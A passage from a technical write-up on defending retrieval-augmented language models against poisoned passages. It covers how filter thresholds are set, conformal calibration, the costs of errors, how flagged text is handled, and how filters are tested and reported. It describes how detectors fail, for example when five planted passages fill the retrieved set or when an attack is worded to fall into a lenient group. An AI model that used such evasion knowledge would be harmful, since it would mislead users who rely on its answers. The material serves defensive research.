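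The parallel probably holds well for opinionated and out-of-distribution passages, where the mistake is to react to style or subject, but less well for disputed facts. A person can usually tell from the surrounding text whether "ignore the previous section" is an attack or an editing note, so a detector can learn the correct label. But a person can't tell from the text how to label the two identical reports about Murati, so a classifier can't learn to separate them unless its features include the source or the date.

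## Setting the threshold and testing the filter

Someone has to decide how high a passage's score must be before the filter acts, whether the score comes from a formula like ZKIP's or from a trained classifier. The choice needs care because the filter checks several passages on every query, and almost all of them are legitimate.

### How many queries a small error rate affects

ZKIP's highest-score rule costs every clean query one benign passage. A filter that wrongly removes only 5% of benign passages sounds far better, but with five passages per query and independent errors it still affects 23% of clean queries:

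$$1 - 0.95^5 = 0.226$$

If a filter wrongly removes 5% of legitimate passages and its errors are independent, about 40% of queries that retrieve ten legitimate passages will lose at least one. To keep that share down to 5% with five passages per query, the builder needs a per-passage false positive rate of about 1%. If the errors cluster, fewer queries lose a passage, but those that do lose more.

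Because attacks are rare, most flags will be false. Suppose that attackers target one query in 1,000 and the filter catches 95% of attacks. Out of 100,000 queries, it catches 95 of the 100 attacks and also flags about 22,600 clean queries. Only 0.4% of the flagged queries are attacks. The table repeats the calculation for lower false-positive rates, on the generous assumption that the filter still catches 95% of attacks:

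| Benign passages flagged | Clean queries affected | Share of flagged queries that are attacks |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 22.6% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 16% |
| 0.02% | 0.1% | 49% |

This problem is hard to see in benchmarks because they contain so many planted passages. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, between 9% and 75% of the retrieved passages were planted, depending on the test. A filter can be precise in such tests even if almost all the passages it flags in ordinary use are false positives.

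### A quantile of clean scores

The simplest way to set a threshold is to run the filter on clean queries and choose the score that only a fixed share of passages, such as 5%, exceed. To limit the share of queries with at least one false positive instead, the builder can take the highest score from each clean query and choose the value that 5% of those scores exceed. This works even if the errors aren't independent.

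The rate in use can differ a lot from the target. Three of the filters that Kumar and Sahaym compared set their thresholds this way:

| Filter | Target false-positive rate | Actual mean rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Perplexity threshold | 1% | 0.3% |
| Cheng and colleagues' filter | 10% | 9.8% |
| DRS | 1% | 10.3% |

DRS missed its target by a factor of ten. Its threshold came from the top 50 passages for each calibration query, but the filter screened only the top ten, which may explain part of the gap. The other two thresholds came from at most 200 clean passages. In a sample that small, the 99th percentile is roughly the second-largest value, so one odd passage can move it considerably.

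Setting the threshold at a quantile of clean scores limits false positives but doesn't limit missed attacks. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, set two detectors to flag 1% of clean queries. Both detectors look for unusual differences between the retrieval scores of the passages in a set. On HotpotQA, with one planted passage per question, each detector stopped 59 of the 60 answers that contained the attacker's claim. With five planted passages per question, neither detector stopped any of the 96 such answers. The five passages filled the retrieved set, leaving no honest passages to contrast with them. Even when the permitted false-positive rate was raised to 20%, none of the six detectors in the study stopped more than four of the 96.

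### The cost of each error

A threshold can also come from the costs of the two errors. Let p be the probability that a passage is planted and ρ be the cost of missing a planted passage divided by the cost of removing an honest one. Keeping the passage has an expected cost of pρ, and removing it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Removal is the cheaper choice when

$$p \ge \tau = \frac{1}{1+\rho}$$

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false positive (ρ = 10), the threshold falls to 0.09, and at ρ = 20 it falls to 0.05. The newspaper column in the last section had an 8% probability of being planted, so the filter would keep it at ρ = 10 and remove it at ρ = 20.

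The rule needs a real probability, but a ZKIP score of 0.65 doesn't mean that a passage is 65% likely to be planted. Even a trained classifier's probability is only valid for the share of planted passages it was calibrated on. Kumar and Sahaym's trained scorer was calibrated on data in which 34% of passages were planted. If one query in 1,000 is attacked and one of its five passages is planted, the real share is one in 5,000. A passage that the scorer rates 50% likely to be planted would then be only 0.04% likely to be planted, assuming that planted and other passages otherwise look the same as they did in the calibration data.

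By the same arithmetic, if one passage in 5,000 is planted and ρ = 10, evidence must be about 500 times as common among planted passages as among honest ones to justify removing a passage. The influence flag in the last section was only 10 times as common among planted passages. Removing a passage because of that flag alone would make sense only if a missed attack did at least 500 times as much harm as a wrongly removed passage. That might be true in a hospital, but the operator should have to state it explicitly.

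The rule also has no effect when a classifier gives every passage a score near 0 or 1. In 12 of the 26 combinations of collection and attack that Kumar and Sahaym tested, the cost rule made the same decisions as a fixed threshold of 0.5. In five of those 12, ρ was 1, so the two rules were identical. The rule could help when the scores were more spread out. In one test on legal contracts, it reduced the total cost of errors by 38%.

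A more serious weakness for output-change filters is the assumption that every false positive does the same harm. The legitimate passages that ZKIP scores highest, such as the only one that states the 14-day return limit, are often the ones whose removal does the most harm. Using an average harm therefore sets ρ too high for these passages and the threshold too low.

### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction is a family of methods for choosing a threshold with a guaranteed average error rate. Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied it to retrieved text in *Principled Context Engineering for RAG*, but to remove irrelevant snippets rather than planted ones.

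Each snippet gets a score, and lower scores mean more relevant. The builder collects n snippets known to be relevant, sorts their scores and sets the threshold at the score in position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where α is the share of relevant snippets that the builder is willing to lose. The filter keeps everything at or below the threshold. A new relevant snippet then has a probability of at least 1 − α of being kept, provided that it comes from the same distribution as the calibration snippets.

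The method met its targets on two collections of multilingual news. With a target of keeping 95% of relevant snippets, the version based on embeddings removed 22% of the text from one collection, and the score for factual quality rose from 0.69 to 0.72. By comparison, a fixed similarity threshold of 0.50 kept 76% of relevant snippets on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points across queries. A language model supplied the relevance labels, so the guarantee applies only to snippets that model would have labeled relevant.

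For a poisoning filter, the builder would replace the relevance score with the anomaly score and the relevant snippets with honest passages. With 200 honest passages and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 191st smallest score. This is the clean quantile with a small correction for sample size and a proven guarantee. The correction matters for strict targets, because with a 99% guarantee the filter can't remove anything until it has at least 99 calibration passages.

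Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a filter's guarantee on changed data. Their method returns two sets of passages for a claim, one that supports it and one that contradicts it. Each set should contain at least one correct passage for a chosen share of the claims that have one. With a target of 90%, a threshold fitted on the fact-checking dataset FEVER reached only 78% on VitaminC, another fact-checking dataset. Even on new claims from FEVER, the supporting sets reached 83% and the contradicting sets 82%, probably because the claims concern different Wikipedia pages, some harder than others.

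### Why factual questions give the wrong threshold

Honest passages score higher on contested questions because there is more for them to change. Suppose a builder calibrates ZKIP on ordinary factual questions and finds that 5% of honest passages score above 0.30. On questions of opinion, 40% might score that high (both percentages are invented). The 5% guarantee still holds for factual questions, but it doesn't cover questions of opinion.

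Adding contested questions to the calibration sample isn't enough, because the guarantee applies only to the average across all honest passages. If 5% of honest passages are opinionated, a filter that keeps only 57% of those and 97% of the rest still keeps 95% overall.

The builder can instead set a separate threshold for each type of question. Jenkins and Cardei tried something similar on FEVER, grouping claims by the first letter of the Wikipedia page they concerned. With a target of 95%, the share of claims with a correct supporting passage rose from 91.4% to 94.6%, and with a target of 90% it rose from 83.3% to 86.9%. The result is promising but unconfirmed, because they chose the grouping after seeing that the original results fell short of the targets.

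For a poisoning filter, the natural groups are the types of conflict described earlier. The builder should sort the calibration queries by the type the classifier predicts, even when the true type is known, because the filter will have only the prediction when it runs. Each group also needs enough calibration queries. An attacker may be able to word a planted passage so that the classifier puts the query in the most lenient group, which is another reason to keep some checks that don't depend on the type.

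Separate thresholds don't make honest and planted passages easier to tell apart. If the threshold for opinions has to rise from 0.30 to 0.70 to keep 95% of honest columns, a planted column that scores 0.55 will pass the filter. If planted and honest columns have similar scores, the filter will also keep 95% of the planted ones. In that case, the operator might as well stop removing passages from this group and use the score for something else.

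### What to do with a flagged passage

Removal is only one possible response to a high score. The options differ mainly in who can still correct a mistake:

| Response | If the passage was honest | If the passage was planted |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it | The user can't see that anything is missing; the operator can restore it for later queries if the system keeps a log | The false claim doesn't reach the answer |
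| Lower its weight | Its information may survive, but the user can't see that it counted for less | It may still mislead the model |
| Send it for review | A reviewer can restore it, after a delay | A reviewer can block it, if the evidence is good enough |
| Show the answers with and without it | The user can see what it contributes | The user sees the false claim and has to recognise it |

An operator can restore a removed passage only for future users. For each removal, the log should record the passage, its score, the threshold and the answer the model would have given with the passage included. Users rarely complain about a source they never saw, so without this record the operator is unlikely to learn about false positives.

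Lowering a passage's weight requires a system that uses weights, such as one that samples passages at random or takes a vote among answers from single passages. It makes both errors smaller, but neither can be reversed. Warning the model is a poor substitute. When Dahal and Xiong added an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence, with one planted passage per question, the share of answers that endorsed the attacker's claim rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. Their warning was general, and one about a particular passage might work better, but the result is a good reason to test such a warning before relying on it.

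Review makes both errors reversible before the user gets an answer, but it is expensive. At a 5% false-positive rate per passage, the 100,000 queries in the earlier example would produce about 22,700 flagged queries. At two minutes each, reviewers would spend more than 750 hours on them, or about eight hours for every attack they found. The cost rule can limit this. If a review costs c times as much as a false positive, and reviewers are always right, review is the cheapest choice when

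$$\frac{c}{\rho} < p < 1 - c$$

With ρ = 10 and c = 0.2, passages with a probability between 2% and 80% go to a reviewer, including the newspaper column at 8%. Kumar and Sahaym allow for this kind of review but don't use it in their main tests. Reviewing documents takes much less work than reviewing queries, because a reviewer who clears a document once can clear it for every later query.

The reviewer needs to see both sides, and the two-sided sets that Jenkins and Cardei propose could supply them. In their example, the claim is that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed by a certain date, and two versions of the same Wikipedia paragraph give 40,625 and 40,627. The method puts the first version in the supporting set and the second in the opposing set. A method that collected only support would hide the contradiction. On VitaminC, with a target of 90%, each set contained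 at least one correct passage for about 92% of claims. The supporting sets averaged 3.3 passages, and fewer than half of those actually supported the claim, so the reviewer would still have to read them. Jenkins and Cardei didn't test planted passages, which would presumably appear in the sets alongside honest ones.

Showing two answers takes little extra compute with ZKIP, because the model has already generated one answer with every passage and one without the flagged passage. For example, the system could write "Four sources name Sam Altman. One page, which we couldn't verify, names Tim Cook." A user who can judge the sources can then correct either error. The drawbacks are that users see the false claim, and that they will start to ignore the second answer if it appears on a quarter of their queries. It makes sense to show both answers only when they differ in substance. Showing both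 also doesn't help when no person reads them, for example when software uses the answer to approve a refund.

For ambiguous questions and questions of opinion, showing both answers is probably best, since the user often wants to know how they differ. Removing the passage is easier to justify when the question is factual and has one answer, especially if the passage also fails a check of its source.

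### Designing the test

A test of the filter should cover ordinary, opinionated, out-of-distribution, disputed and ambiguous material. For each kind, it should run the same queries with and without a planted passage. The planted passage should suit the material, such as a planted opinion column among honest columns or a false correction among honest corrections. The number of planted passages should also vary, because Dahal and Xiong's detectors failed so completely when it rose from one to five.

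Dahal and Xiong recommend saving four answers for every query, one for each combination of clean or poisoned passages with the defence on or off, while keeping everything else fixed. Comparing the two answers from clean passages shows the harm the filter does when nobody is attacking.

For each kind of material, the builder should report the false-positive rate per passage and per query, the miss rate, and the share of valid answers or viewpoints that survive the filter:

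$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\text{valid answers given both with and without the filter}}{\text{valid answers given without the filter}}$$

If the unfiltered response gives two birth years for Michael Jordan, 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor, and the filtered response gives only 1963, the share of answers kept is 50%. For a question of opinion, someone lists the viewpoints in the retrieved passages beforehand and then counts how many the response mentions.

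The number of passages needed follows from the usual formula for a proportion. To estimate a false-positive rate of 5% to within 2 points, with 95% confidence, the builder needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}{0.02^2} \approx 456$$

benign passages of each kind, or about 2,280 for all five. The formula assumes that they are independent. Passages retrieved for the same question aren't, because a model that guesses will give them all high scores. If each query supplies five passages and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, the requirement rises to about 820. The builder also has to choose the threshold on different queries from those in the test.

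The test passages should be as long as those the real system retrieves. Cattan and colleagues found that short search snippets for the question "When did Toyota first come?" gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, which looks like a factual dispute. The full articles showed that the dates referred to different events in the company's history. A test built from the snippets would have included an apparent disagreement between sources that came only from shortening the text.

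### Where the test material can come from

Existing datasets cover some of these groups well and others hardly at all:

| Material | Possible source | What the builder has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Natural Questions, with PoisonedRAG's planted texts | Planted texts that don't repeat the question |
| Opinionated | The 115 opinion and research queries in CONFLICTS; the ProCon arguments in *MillStone* | Labels for individual passages; planted opinion pieces |
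| Out-of-distribution | Specialist passages mixed into general results | The whole set |
| Disputed | VitaminC; some of the opinion and research queries in CONFLICTS | Questions in place of claims; honest corrections matched with planted ones |
| Ambiguous | RAMDocs; the complementary queries in CONFLICTS | Stronger attacks than a swapped answer |

RAMDocs is the easiest to use. Wang and colleagues provide about 1,900 documents that support a valid answer, far more than 456. Some answers have several supporting documents and others only one, so a builder can report the false-positive rate separately for answers that depend on a single document.

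VitaminC pairs each claim with different versions of the same Wikipedia paragraph. In the sample Jenkins and Cardei used, 1,196 of 2,000 claims had both supporting and contradicting evidence. Many of these cases resemble an update more than a lasting dispute such as the length of the Nile, but they supply contradictory passages that no attacker planted.

*Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025), the third work to use the name RAGuard, presents a benchmark of claims fact-checked by PolitiFact, along with verified evidence and misleading Reddit discussions. The discussions were not written for the benchmark, so they are more realistic than passages with a swapped answer. RAG systems performed significantly worse when given the misleading evidence.

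To test a filter on these discussions, the builder has to decide what counts as a false positive. A Reddit post that sincerely repeats a false rumour isn't a poisoning attack, so removing it is an error if the filter is meant to stop attacks, but correct if the filter is meant to improve answers. Such passages should be labelled honest but misleading and reported separately. Otherwise two builders could run the same filter on the same data and report very different false-positive rates.

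*Worse than Zero-shot?* also suggests classifying documents by how subjective they are. Removing documents for being subjective would penalise every honest opinion column. The classification would be more useful for sorting the test passages into groups.

The builder can get more material by running the filter on real queries without letting it remove anything. If 0.4% of flagged queries are attacks, as in the earlier example, a random sample of 200 flagged passages will contain about one planted passage on average, and nearly all the rest will be honest. Someone can read the honest passages and record how many are opinionated, unusual or on one side of a dispute. This shows which honest passages the filter flags, but not how often it flags each kind. To estimate those rates, the builder also needs to sort a random sample of unflagged passages into the same categories.

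### Why a lower attack success rate isn't enough

Most papers emphasise the attack success rate, which can improve while the system gets worse. Dahal and Xiong tested an adapted version of TrustRAG on 100 HotpotQA questions, with one planted passage per question. Without the defence, 60 answers contained the attacker's claim. The defence removed the claim from 20 of those answers but introduced it into 20 others, so the total was still 60. Counting only the prevented attacks would have made it seem that the defence stopped a third of the attacks that succeeded without it.

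The researchers read the 20 new cases and found that only six endorsed the false claim, while the other 14 mentioned it to question or reject it. Of the 20 prevented cases, 16 had endorsed it. When a language model, instead of a program searching for the words, judged whether each answer endorsed the claim, the total was 35 without the defence and 11 with it.

The choice of scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two defences. On Natural Questions with one planted passage per question, 46 answers contained the attacker's claim with TrustRAG and 42 with a keyword-voting defence adapted from RobustRAG. The judge counted 7 answers that endorsed the claim with TrustRAG and 20 with the voting defence.

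The method for counting successful attacks is especially important for contested questions. A response that says "one source gives 1998, but three others give 1963" reports the disagreement properly, yet a word search counts it as a successful attack. A filter that deletes every dissenting passage would score better, so word matching rewards the false positives that the builder is trying to avoid.

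Tests also need to report the filter's effect on clean queries separately. With TrustRAG, the share of clean HotpotQA answers that happened to contain the attacker's claim rose from 17% to 29%. The share under attack stayed at 60%, so the gap between clean and poisoned queries narrowed by 12 points. Reporting only the gap could make this look like an improvement.

A judge model can disagree with people or fail to reach a definite verdict. In a human check of 100 answers, the judge agreed with people on 64 of its 69 definite verdicts about endorsement, but on only 50 of 68 about correctness. It was uncertain about the correctness of 147 of TrustRAG's answers to 200 clean HotpotQA questions. Dahal and Xiong conclude that they can't say whether the defence preserves the quality of clean answers. They also note that they adapted the defences to a common system, so the results may not match those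 of the original versions.

### What to report

Kumar and Sahaym give six rules for reporting tests of this kind of filter:

1. Describe how the planted passages differ from clean ones, including how often they contain the question word for word and how their lengths compare.
2. Remove at least two of those differences, one at a time, and report the results even when nothing changes.
3. Give the miss rate and the false-positive rate at the threshold the filter will really use, along with any measure of ranking. If the filter outputs probabilities, check them at a realistic share of planted passages.
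4. State how many different score values the filter produces, because thresholds can't differ much when there are only a few.
5. Compare filters at the same false-positive rate, or over a range of stated costs.
6. When an edited attack gets past a filter, show that the system still retrieves the passage and that the false claim is still in it.

The first two rules are needed because a shortcut can easily inflate a result. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the target question from the start of PoisonedRAG's planted passages, the miss rate of Cheng and colleagues' filter on Natural Questions rose from 19% to 76%, with almost no change in its false-positive rate. Testing only one difference can mislead, because the one that matters can vary by dataset. On financial reports, removing the question raised the miss rate of Kumar and Sahaym's own scorer by 42 points, while matching passage lengths raised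 it by one point. On medical abstracts, the increases were less than one point and 98 points, respectively.

The third and fifth rules matter most for false positives. A filter that removes everything never misses an attack, so Kumar and Sahaym say that a filter with a miss rate of zero and a false-positive rate above one half is not a detector. The sixth rule guards against overstating how much a filter's misses matter. After Kumar and Sahaym removed both differences from the medical passages, the system retrieved only 18% of the planted passages, and their scorer missed all of those.

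None of the six rules requires separate false-positive rates for different kinds of honest passage. A builder should report these rates too, along with the number of passages used to calculate each one and the share of valid answers kept.
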